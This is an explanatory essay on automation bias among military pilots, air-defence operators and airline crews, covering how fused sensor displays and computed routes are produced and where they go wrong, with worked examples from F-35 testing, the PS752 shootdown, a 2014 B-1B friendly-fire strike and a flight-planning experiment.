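# Automation bias in military pilots and operators: relying on fused displays, computed routes and machine recommendations

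## What automation bias is and what an integrated cockpit shows

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. Psychologists working with NASA introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots, and writers now also apply it to doctors, drivers and intelligence analysts. The problem is acute for military crews. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to trust a symbol that labels an aircraft as an enemy, or a line on a map that shows a route to fly. Computers produce the symbol and the line from raw data, meaning what a sensor or instrument reports before a computer combines or interprets it. In a modern cockpit, much of that data never appears on the pilot's displays.

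### Separate displays and the fused picture

Older cockpits left the crew to combine information from separate sources. Scott McLaren, a former F-16 pilot, described this work in a 2018 interview with the defence writer Robbin Laird. The radar is on one display and the targeting data on another. A third may show a picture from Link 16, the radio network that allied aircraft and ships use to share what they detect. Other information arrives by voice. The pilot puts all of it together in his head, and every radio exchange disturbs the picture he is building, so even the best pilots lose parts of it.

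Suppose the radar shows a contact forty miles ahead, the warning receiver picks up a fighter's radar in roughly the same direction, and a controller reports an enemy pair to the north. The panel doesn't connect the three reports, so the pilot has to decide whether they refer to one aircraft or several. This is slow and easy to get wrong, but a pilot who combines the reports himself has a fair chance of noticing when they don't fit together.

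In an integrated cockpit, a computer combines data from several sensors and data links into a single display, called the fused picture. It shows each object as a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The F-35 is the best-known example. *Strike Fighter Partners With Pilot*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA, describes the display that the aircraft's designers intended. The pilot would see an overhead view with circles for air targets, triangles for ground targets, and a short line from each hostile aircraft showing the range of its missiles. Putting the cursor on an air target would open a box with a suggested identity, a degree of confidence and the names of the contributing sensors. The article relies on a Lockheed Martin programme director and predates the aircraft's entry into service, so it is evidence only of the manufacturer's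 intentions.

The confidence figure and the list of sensors appear when the pilot looks for them. The list names the sensors but doesn't show their data, so a pilot who reads "radar" can't tell from it how clean the radar echo was. AFCEA adds that pilots can set the display to break the fused information down into its elements. Pilots can therefore check the evidence behind a label, but this takes an extra step that reading the label doesn't.

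Navigation has changed in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, pointed out that flight management computers no longer just fly the aircraft but also calculate fuel-efficient paths, diagnose malfunctions, and recommend or carry out decisions. Route guidance is a path that a machine computes and shows to the operator to follow, so the operator receives a finished result, as with a track.

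An integrated cockpit changes what good judgement requires. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, by Mosier, distinguishes correspondence, which is whether a judgement matches the world outside, from coherence, which is whether the pieces of information in front of the pilot agree with one another. A pilot looking out of the window can often judge by eye and feel, but one using computed displays has to judge the outside world by checking that the information is coherent. Mosier describes this as a shift from intuition towards analysis, which is awkward because designers built the displays partly to reduce the analysis pilots have to do.

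### Why designers integrated the displays

The case for integration began with pilot workload. McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force research laboratory rather than for an aircraft manufacturer, wrote in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* that digital avionics gave fighters new capabilities but also made more work for the pilot and perhaps reduced reliability. Designers increasingly saw automation as the solution.

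The F-35 programme made the same argument at greater length. SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012), an unsigned piece written from the programme's point of view, criticises earlier fighters for adding one new sensor and display after another. The information a pilot needed was somewhere in the cockpit, but he had to find it and relate it to the rest before acting, and while absorbed in one display he neglected everything else. The piece admits that the designers had set out about fifteen years earlier to achieve "low workload", but gave that up as unrealistic for a target area dense with modern threats. They aimed instead for a workload that a single pilot can manage.

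McLaren illustrated the benefit with a notional ten-minute engagement. He told Laird that an F-16 pilot would spend almost all of it building a good picture, while the F-35 presents one in less than a minute. He had flown both aircraft, and his account of the F-16 is convincing. But he was a Lockheed Martin test pilot when he gave it, and the ten minutes are an illustration, not a measurement, so the figures are best treated as a manufacturer's claim.

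Better crew performance also doesn't prove that the crew's workload is lighter. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated monitor that prompted them about events. The monitor was right on 88 events out of 100. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events on average, against 84 for those without it. But the aided students found the tasks just as difficult, reported just as much effort, and were no better at the manual steering task they performed at the same time. They also scored almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying every prompt and ignoring everything else. These results don't refute McLaren, because the experiment tested students using a gauge monitor, not fighter pilots using a fused picture.

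### Four stages of automation

"Automated" can describe very different systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a machine can do for a person into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. At each stage, the machine may do a little of the work or nearly all of it.

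| Stage | Cockpit example | What remains for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A radar return on a scope | Working out what it is, deciding, acting |
| Interpreting | A fused track with the label "hostile" | Deciding what to do about it, acting |
| Recommending a decision | A computed route around a missile site | Accepting or refusing, then flying it |
| Acting | Automatic ground avoidance, which takes the controls and pulls up | Almost nothing, unless the pilot can override in time |

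The boundaries between the stages are less sharp than they appear in the table. A digital radar filters its echoes before displaying them, so even a "raw" return involves some interpretation. Each stage also depends on the ones before it. If the computer has placed the missile site in the wrong valley, the route around it will be wrong too, however good the routing software, and a pilot who looks only at the route will see no sign of the mistake.

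McDaniel used a scale of ten levels of delegation and thought the higher levels better suited to functions that are highly reliable and of low criticality. Automatic ground avoidance is highly reliable, but few functions are more critical. Air forces automate it anyway because a pilot who has blacked out or become disoriented cannot do it himself. Automation bias occurs mainly in the middle of the scale, where a person still decides whether to accept a conclusion the machine has reached.

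### Commission, omission and the neighbouring terms

Mosier and colleagues used the term "automation bias" in the title of a 1996 paper. Two years later, Mosier's group published a definition that is still the usual starting point: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and people take this one because it often works.

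Skitka describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output although other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because the cockpit computer calls for it, even though the gauges are normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A pilot might let the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter is in plain view.

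Definitions of automation bias differ on whether the operator must have had contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes any tendency to rely too much on an automated system and treats doing so despite contradictory evidence as the severe form. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) requires that contrary evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument agrees with it is unlucky rather than biased. It would also exclude errors by an operator whose workload was unreasonable.

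The stricter reading seems better because it keeps investigators from blaming a crew for missing what nobody could have seen. But it is hard to apply to integrated displays. Jovchevski and colleagues refer to "readily accessible" evidence, and it is not obvious whether that includes a confidence figure that a pilot with four seconds to spare must move the cursor to see. Designers in effect settle that question when they decide what to leave off the main screen.

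The same philosophers distinguish two forms of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator never looks at the contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the operator sees the conflict but follows the machine's recommendation anyway. An accident report may record the same wrong action in both cases, but a reminder to check would only help with the weak form.

Weak automation bias is close to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Researchers long studied the two separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency still refers to how a person monitors a system, and automation bias to what the person then decides. Complacency can go on for years without consequence if the system happens not to fail.

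People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine output that is correct or more reliable than their own judgement. Older papers call the resulting neglect of good automation "disuse". Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes later discounted its advice, even though it still outperformed human judgement. Kahn and colleagues also include a military case in which a bias against the machine caused the harm.

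### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

A decision aid is any system that gives a person a conclusion or recommendation. The advice may be right or wrong, and the person may follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Pilot follows the advice | Pilot rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Justified reliance | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error, if other evidence contradicted the advice | Justified override |

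A fighter pilot's display marks an approaching aircraft as hostile, and the aircraft is an enemy. A pilot who accepts the label and prepares to engage has relied on the machine correctly. But a pilot who saw two false "hostile" labels last week may decide that this is a third and fly on into missile range.

Now suppose the aircraft is friendly but its identification transponder has failed, and its track follows a return corridor that the pilot heard about at the morning briefing. If the pilot fires anyway, he makes a commission error. If he compares the track with the briefed route, asks the controller and holds fire, he has correctly overridden the machine through verification. Verification means comparing a machine's conclusion with raw data or another independent source before acting.

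The table also applies when the system reports nothing, since that amounts to advice that nothing is there. If a wingman calls out a contact and the pilot dismisses it because the fused picture is empty, the pilot has made an omission error.

The table records only outcomes, so a pilot who accepts a correct label without checking it lands in the same cell as one who checks it first. A count of caught errors can also mislead, because it leaves out the correct labels a pilot rejects. Suppose 95 of 100 labels are right. A pilot who accepts them all makes 5 mistakes. A more suspicious pilot who catches 4 of the 5 wrong labels but rejects 10 of the right ones makes 11. The suspicious pilot scores higher on caught errors. Which pilot did better, though, depends on how much harm each mistake does, and shooting down a friend is a different kind of loss from letting an enemy come too close.

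Ideally, both pilots would have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that affects how far people rely on a machine, and an attitude may not match the facts. A track that three sensors support in clear air deserves more trust than one that rests on a single radar under jamming, though both may appear as the same circle. A pilot who trusts the display at one fixed level will trust the jammed track too much and the clear one too little, even if that level is right on average.

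## How sensor data becomes a single picture, and how that picture goes wrong

A track supported by three sensors and a track based on one jammed radar can look alike because the computer discards most of the information that distinguishes them before it displays them. The computer detects objects, converts each sensor's measurements to a common frame, matches detections with tracks, estimates positions, combines the evidence about identity, and displays the result. Each step discards some information because pilots couldn't read the data otherwise. As with the four stages of automation, a mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones.

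The mathematics is standard, but the settings vary by application. Mitchell and Schuck (2024), both Lockheed Martin engineers, write in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that every practical fusion engine needs tuning to a particular application before it performs acceptably on real data. According to Mitchell's slides for the paper, the tuning depends on one platform's sensors, its computing hardware, and a limited range of objects to track. The numbers in the examples below are therefore illustrations, not the settings of a real aircraft.

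### Detection and the common frame

A radar receives noise all the time, with or without an echo. The computer divides the radar's field of view into small cells of range and direction, and reports a detection when the power in a cell exceeds a threshold. For the simplest kind of noise, the chance that an empty cell exceeds it is:

false-alarm probability = e^(−threshold ÷ average noise power)

A detection threshold of 13.8 times the average noise power gives a false-alarm probability of one in a million, so a radar that tests a million cells per scan will still produce about one false detection each scan. Raising the threshold removes false detections, but it also removes weak echoes from small or distant aircraft. The pilot can't distinguish an echo just below the threshold from empty sky.

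The computer then has to put all the detections on one map. A fighter's radar measures range and an angle from the aircraft's nose, while a wingman's radar measures from another place and at a slightly different time. To convert both sets of measurements into map positions, the computer needs each aircraft's position, heading and clock time. A heading error of one degree shifts the plotted position of a target 60 km away by about 1 km. A message that arrives four seconds late causes a similar error if the target is flying at 250 metres per second and the computer doesn't correct for the delay.

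Random errors tend to average out over many measurements, but a fixed heading error does not. It rotates every detection by the same angle, so the track looks smooth but is in the wrong place. The pilot sees only the position on the map, without the angle the radar measured or the heading the computer used to convert that angle to a position.

### Matching detections with tracks

The computer next has to decide which detection belongs to which track. It predicts where each tracked object should be now and accepts detections that fall close enough to the prediction. The limit is the distance gate. In one dimension, the computer calculates:

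d = (measured position − predicted position) ÷ √(track variance + sensor variance)

Variance is the square of the typical error. If the track's typical error is 150 metres and the sensor's is 200, the combined figure is 250 metres. A detection 300 metres from the prediction has a d of 1.2, and one 1,000 metres away has a d of 4. With the gate set at 3, the computer adds the nearer detection to the track and rejects the farther one. In more dimensions, the calculation uses a matrix:

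d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the measurement, ẑ is the prediction, and S is the matrix describing their combined uncertainty. S makes a difference between z and ẑ count for less in directions the sensor measures poorly. In two dimensions, a gate at d² = 9.21 accepts 99 percent of correct detections, provided the errors follow a bell curve and are as large as the engineers assumed.

A narrow gate can reject a detection from an aircraft that turned sharply, so the computer starts a new track and one aircraft appears as two. A wide gate can merge two aircraft in close formation, or swap the tracks of two aircraft that cross, leaving a "friendly" label on the wrong one. People can confuse tracks too, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988. Some systems keep several possible matches open for a few scans, but then they settle on one, and the pilot doesn't see the others even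 if one was almost as likely.

### Estimating position

When two estimates refer to the same object, the computer weights each by one divided by its variance, so the more precise estimate counts for more:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The two positions are x₁ and x₂, their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and σ is the error of the combined estimate. If two independent estimates each have an error of 100 metres, the combined error is about 71 metres. If one of the errors is 300 metres instead, the combined error is about 95 metres, so the poorer sensor helps only a little.

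This improvement depends on the estimates being independent. If both rely on the same faulty navigation data, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. For two equally precise estimates, the actual error is:

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

The correlation between the errors, ρ, is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If two estimates each have an error of 100 metres, the combined error is 71 metres at a correlation of 0, 87 metres at 0.5 and 100 metres at 1. A computer programmed to treat the errors as independent reports 71 metres in all three cases. Given ten copies of one 100-metre estimate, it would report an error of 32 metres.

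When engineers don't know how much error two estimates share, they can combine them with a more cautious formula called covariance intersection. If each estimate has an error of 100 metres, the formula leaves the combined error at 100 metres. It does this even when the estimates are independent and combining them would really reduce the error.

Combining the estimates also hides disagreement between them. Suppose two sensors, each with a typical error of 100 metres, place the same aircraft at positions 400 metres apart. The expected difference is about 141 metres, so d is 2.8 and the pair passes a gate of 3. The computer plots the midpoint and reports an error of 71 metres, the same as if the sensors had agreed exactly. A pilot who saw both positions might suspect there were two aircraft.

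### Identity and double counting

Evidence about identity includes transponder replies, the radar signals an aircraft emits, its flight path, and reports from others. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine it:

new odds of hostile = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the aircraft were hostile than if it were not. Suppose one in ten aircraft in the area is hostile, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A fighter's receiver then picks up a signal that a hostile aircraft is nine times as likely to emit as any other aircraft. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives 9 to 9, or a 50 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile.

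Suppose the fighter sends this report to two other aircraft. Each adds the report to its own track and sends that track back, and the first fighter's computer treats the returned tracks as new evidence.

| Times the computer counts the report | Odds of hostile | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Once | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twice | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three times | 81 to 1 | about 99% |

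The network has turned one ambiguous signal into near certainty. Three aircraft seem to have detected the same thing, although only one detected anything. A network can prevent this by labelling each report with its origin, or by sharing only what each aircraft's own sensors measured. Without such a safeguard, adding more aircraft can make the error worse.

The result also depends on the assumed share of aircraft that are hostile and the likelihood ratio assigned to a report, neither of which the pilot normally sees. Assuming that one aircraft in ten is hostile may be reasonable near the front but far too high over a friendly airfield. Even where one in ten is right, if engineers set the likelihood ratio at 9 when the true figure is 3, the computer calculates a 50 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile after one report, when the correct figure is 25 percent.

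### What reaches the display

The display has to turn a probability into a symbol. Suppose it marks an aircraft as hostile when the probability is above 95 percent. The aircraft in the example then stays "unknown" if the computer counts the report once, but becomes "hostile" if it counts the same report three times. The operator can't tell from the change of symbol whether the computer received new evidence or counted old evidence again.

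Double counting also distorts any confidence figure shown beside the label. In this example the figure would read 99 percent, so a pilot who checked it would have less reason to doubt the label. A list of contributing sources would help only if it showed that all three reports came from the same receiver. Researchers have used an F-16 simulator to study how pilots use fused confidence scores.

The display must also remove old tracks. An aircraft that no sensor has detected for a minute could be miles from its last known position, so leaving its symbol there would mislead the pilot. But removing the symbol makes the area look empty when the aircraft may still be there.

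### How the F-35 combines its data

Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, explained how the F-35 combines sensor data at an aviation forum in June 2018. Aviation Today (2018) reported that his example had 35 aircraft near a single F-35. The fusion engine can send the resulting picture to other forces as well as to the pilot.

A paper from the same forum, *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (2018), lists display clutter among the problems the programme tried to solve in order to give the pilot accurate information in time to act on it. Lockheed Martin's *Outsight In* (2024) describes fusion as merging sensor data into "relevant information for pilots". Before the flight, engineers have to decide much of what counts as relevant.

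According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), engineers added a control for selecting a single sensor because of concern that test pilots wouldn't be able to isolate one without the rest of the suite joining in. This makes verification possible, though a control that suits a test pilot may be too slow for a pilot under attack.

The aircraft also depends on mission data files, which engineers prepare on the ground for particular parts of the world. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) calls these files essential for the mission systems to work properly. In its chapter for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E warned that engineers would not finish testing and optimising the files against modern threats until 2020, because the laboratory lacked the necessary signal generators. A year later, DOT&E reported that even the planned upgrade would leave too few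 generators to simulate a realistic, dense group of enemy radars. A pilot can't tell from an identity label how well engineers tested the file behind it.

### False and duplicate tracks

The most detailed public findings about F-35 fusion date from the mid-2010s. In an early software version, 2BS5, fusion of data from the aircraft's own sensors and from outside sources was "still deficient", according to the test office, as quoted by Business Insider. The Distributed Aperture System, a set of infrared cameras around the airframe, was producing many false alarms and false target tracks.

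DOT&E's chapter for fiscal 2015 attributed ambiguous threat displays partly to fusion problems in Block 2B, the software on the F-35s that the Marine Corps declared ready for combat in July 2015. DOT&E later reported that an Air Force assessment of six aircraft with the next version, completed in July 2016, had found "unacceptable problems in fusion and electronic warfare".

One fault was the duplicate track, in which the radar and the infrared targeting camera would detect the same target and the computer would show it as two, according to the 2016 findings cited in *F-35 Continues to Stumble* by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the programme. Some pilots switched off sensors to make the extra target disappear. DOT&E called this "unacceptable for combat".

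This looks like a failure to match detections with the right track. The pilots made the display coherent, in Mosier's sense that its parts agreed, but only by switching off a sensor and losing its evidence. If there had been two aircraft, this might have hidden one of them.

Ground targets caused similar trouble. Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017), drawing on the test office's report, describes several false tracks appearing when only one enemy radar was transmitting. Tracks disappeared when they timed out, and the pilot could not bring them back. This is a serious problem with missile radars, which often transmit only briefly. The pilot then has only memory to rely on, and may never know the radar was there if they were looking elsewhere.

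Defense Update adds that F-35s share erroneous tracks over their data link, so one aircraft's mistake can spread through a formation. An opinion piece, The National Interest's *F-35* (2018), claims that pilots usually found out which targets were real by asking one another by radio. Shared tracks weaken that check, because another pilot's confirmation adds no evidence if his display is repeating the first aircraft's track instead of showing a target his own sensors detected independently.

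Inside Defense reported that in fiscal 2016 testers found that the E-3, a large radar surveillance aircraft, had the same trouble as the F-35 in consistently combining data from its own and outside sensors into a single track. The E-3 carries a crew of operators, so a single pilot's workload can't explain that result.

In its 2016 chapter, DOT&E noted that F-35 pilots using Block 2B could not confirm the coordinates loaded into GPS-guided bombs, and included this among shortfalls that raised the risk of killing friendly troops. The aircraft didn't show the coordinates, so even a careful pilot could not check them against the intended target. DOT&E reported the same limitation in its 2017 chapter, this time in weapons tests.

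The public record doesn't show how much of this Lockheed Martin has fixed. The test teams completed the F-35's initial operational testing in September 2023, but DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024 leaves out the effectiveness results, which are in a classified report. The latest chapter, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), doesn't mention fusion or false tracks. That could be because the faults are gone or because the findings are classified.

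The same chapter suggests that repairs may not last. DOT&E could not assess the combat effectiveness of the newest software for the older hardware because testing had been inadequate. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against that software during the year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Six of the reports were in the most severe category. The programme had planned three iterations of the software and needed at least thirteen, although the test teams found the most recent one more stable.

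Pilots sometimes have to reset the mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system doesn't record these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. DOT&E concludes that the reliability figures don't accurately reflect how unstable the systems are. A pilot who wanted to match his trust to the systems' reliability would have trouble finding out how reliable they are.

### Flight PS752 and the misaligned radar

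On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's air defences were on alert after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), Iran's investigators traced the sequence of errors to the recent move of a missile unit, whose radar was misaligned by 107 degrees after it was moved.

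World of Aviation reports that the airliner was heading 309 degrees, roughly north-west, but the unit read its heading as 056 degrees, roughly north-east. The two headings differ by 107 degrees, and a rotation of that size would place an aircraft 10 km from the radar about 16 km from its true position. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching from the south-west, and the operators took it for a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards Tehran.

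South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar for shooting down Ukrainian jet*, an Agence France-Presse report, quotes Iran's aviation authority as blaming a human error in the alignment procedure. By this account, the radar detected a real aircraft, but its measurements were converted incorrectly to map positions. A single track could have looked normal, because a fixed rotation leaves its movement smooth. To notice the error, the operator needed an outside reference, such as the known position of another aircraft.

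The operator himself concluded that the target was hostile and decided to fire. Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian investigation, notes that, according to Iran's final report, the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify targets and get approval. AIN reports that he fired the first missile without receiving confirmation. The military had cleared the flight to depart, so part of Iran's air-defence system knew about the airliner.

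It is less clear whether that knowledge reached the missile unit. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian investigation, finds that Iran's final report shows that a military centre had access to civilian radar data and flight information for PS752, but not whether anyone passed this information to the unit. If nobody did, the operator had no contrary evidence in front of him, and his misreading of the track was not automation bias on the strict definition. Firing without approval was still a failure of verification.

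A call to the centre might not have been enough either. If the operator had described the target by its displayed position, staff would have found no airliner there. To find the error, they would have had to ask why the flight they had just cleared was missing from the unit's picture.

The Canadian Forensic Team disputed Iran's explanation. It called the claim that the unit had been on standby or inactive for more than an hour "significantly lacking in credibility", given the high alert, and pointed out that Iran had not explained why the system would be misaligned only after a short move. The Canadian analysis discusses a misalignment of 105 degrees instead of 107, which makes little practical difference. The misalignment could account for the wrong heading, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles.

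### The B-1B and the invisible strobes

On 9 June 2014, a US B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs on friendly troops in southern Afghanistan, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan. The troops had been waiting for helicopters when they came under fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that some of them moved to higher ground without telling their commander. The commander and the air controller on the ground then mistook their muzzle flashes for enemy fire and directed the bomber there.

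The soldiers wore infrared strobes to mark themselves as friendly. Night-vision goggles can detect the strobes because the goggles amplify near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red. The bomber's Sniper targeting pod could not detect them because its thermal camera works at much longer wavelengths.

Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan friendly-fire incident* quotes the military investigation's finding that the ground commander, the controller and the aircrew all mistakenly believed the pod could see the strobes. The controller mentioned more than once that friendly forces were wearing strobes, and the crew assured him that it could identify them. The crew saw none near the muzzle flashes and, as The Washington Times (2015) reported, concluded that the flashes must be coming from the enemy.

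The crew also looked through night-vision goggles, which could have detected the strobes from up to 7,000 metres away, according to Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014). The bomber was flying a five-mile (about 8,000-metre) orbit, which The Washington Times reported was outside the goggles' range.

Bayes' rule shows how much the crew's belief about the pod mattered. Suppose the pod could detect a friendly strobe 95 times out of 100. Seeing no strobe would then be 20 times more likely if the people below were enemies, and even odds would become 20 to 1, or about a 95 percent chance that they were enemies. But the actual pod would show no strobe in either case, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and even odds should have stayed even. The goggles were equally uninformative beyond their range, so combining the two checks should not have changed the odds either.

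The absence of strobes added no evidence to the ground team's mistaken report that the target was hostile, because the pod could not detect strobes. The crew accepted the controller's identification and told him that it saw none. Both he and the crew believed that the pod could detect them, so the crew's answer would have seemed to support his identification.

People later disagreed about how far to blame the equipment. After a television report raised the question again, B-1 crews said in *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) that the limitation belonged to the pod and was not unique to their aircraft. Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, concluded that the deaths could have been avoided if the team had understood its system, followed standard tactics and communicated effectively. The pod's limitation was real, but it was the people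 using it who concluded from a blank image that they were looking at an enemy.

The four crew members looked for the strobes with both the pod and the goggles, so the strike doesn't fit the usual picture of an operator who accepts a machine's answer without checking. A rule telling them to check a second sensor would not have helped. According to the Washington Times, the investigation found that none of them knew about the pod's limitation. They needed to know what each sensor could detect, and from how far away.

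## How computed routes are produced, and why operators accept bad ones

The B-1B's crew could look at the ground and draw a conclusion from it, even though the conclusion was wrong. A pilot who follows route guidance has less information to judge by, because the display shows a line but little of the threat, terrain and fuel data used to compute it.

### From a threat map to a line

A route planner starts with a map of known threats. For each missile site, the map holds a position and an estimate of how likely the site is to hit an aircraft at a given distance and height. Terrain changes the estimate because ridges block radar. The computer covers the map with points joined by short legs and gives each leg a penalty, which usually combines time, fuel and exposure to threats.

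Minutes and the chance of being shot down have no common unit, so somebody has to set an exchange rate. Take a simple illustrative formula:

cost = minutes + 200 × risk

Risk is the probability of losing the aircraft on the way. The 200 means that a one percent chance of loss counts the same as two extra minutes in the air. Fuel can be another term in the formula or a limit, in which case the computer rejects any route that leaves too little to get home.

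The computer then searches for the route with the lowest total penalty. The standard method goes back to an algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The starting point gets a total of zero. At each step, the computer takes the point with the lowest total among those it has reached but not yet processed. It adds the penalty for each leg leading out of that point and records the new total for the neighbouring point if it is the lowest found so far. The search ends when the destination has the lowest total of the points left, because any other route to it would have to pass through a point whose total is already at least as high.

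This method adds up the risks of the legs, which slightly overstates the total. Two legs with a 5 percent risk each have a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, rather than 10 percent. A planner can correct this by adding up −ln(1 − risk) for each leg instead. The sum also treats the legs as independent, which is a harder problem. If the crew of the first radar detects the aircraft and warns the next site, the later legs become more dangerous than the map indicates.

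Now suppose the search has come down to two routes.

| | Minutes | Risk on the map | Cost on the map | True risk | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 40 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Route B | 50 | 0.02 | 54 | 0.12 | 74 |

Using its map, the computer scores route A at 60 and route B at 54, where lower is better, so it shows B. But an unlisted mobile radar covers part of B and raises its true risk to 0.12. With the radar included, B would score 74, and A would be the better choice. The calculation doesn't include the radar, so the computer keeps showing B and still reports 54 if the pilot asks for its score.

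It would help the pilot to know how far Route B's true risk could exceed the estimate before Route A became the better choice. Route B has the lower total only while its true risk is below 0.05, the point at which both routes total 60. The line on the display shows neither that margin nor the exchange rate. At any rate below 125, the computer would have shown A instead. At 100, for example, A would total 50 and B would total 52. Whoever set the rate at 200, perhaps months earlier in an office, therefore influenced which route the pilot was shown and made part of his decision.

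An "optimal" route is guaranteed to be the best only for the map the search used and the weights it gave to competing factors. The search also discards the routes it rejects, so the pilot can't tell how much better the chosen route was than the alternatives.

### Airline pilots and a poor suggestion

The best-documented experiment on this problem, and one of the oldest, is reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours, used a computer system to reroute flights around bad weather. They all worked through the same four flights, with ten pilots using each of the system's three versions.

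One group drew its own routes on the map, and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. A second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third group had all these tools, and the computer also showed a suggested route at the start.

On the important flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms, some rising to 43,000 feet, blocked the route, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have closed the gap, but the software treated the forecast as certain. As with an unlisted radar, the route looked safe because the computer's map didn't show the possible danger.

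One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern one, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer and four of the ten who saw its suggestion from the start. Writers on automation often cite the 40 percent in the last group, but the groups were small, and Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this split. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as one against four about three times in ten. The difference is in the direction the researchers expected, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

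Another of the flights gives it some support. The pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms, and all 30 chose the north. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, two drew the same one and six chose a path farther away. The difference was statistically significant. Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made an error, but the computer had changed how much distance the pilots kept from the storm.

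Layton and colleagues recorded the pilots thinking aloud, which makes the study more useful than its counts alone would. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose them one leg at a time. To pick the leg that turned back towards the destination, they zoomed in, saw how close it came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the weather, and accepted it, usually without considering that the forecast might be wrong.

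The pilots who took the bad eastern route had put effort into the decision. All 30 pilots looked at the weather radar on that flight. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion also worked out at least one other kind of detour in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them tried a western route but dropped it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They saw no other option, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without testing it in the same way. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

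The pilots' behavior doesn't fit neatly into either form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. They had looked at the relevant data, which rules out the weak form, but it wasn't quite a case of seeing that the data conflicted with the suggestion and following the suggestion anyway. They treated the suggestion as the default and needed a reason to prefer an alternative. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" too shallow a label for this, which seems right, since a reminder to consider alternatives would have done little for pilots who were already doing so.

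The pilots without computer-generated routes also made poor choices. On a flight where storms blocked the direct path and the wind favoured the northern side, four of the ten went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Some had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot's detour around the entire storm system used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route. Only one pilot in this group chose the bad eastern route, after picking each leg separately and never comparing the whole route with an alternative.

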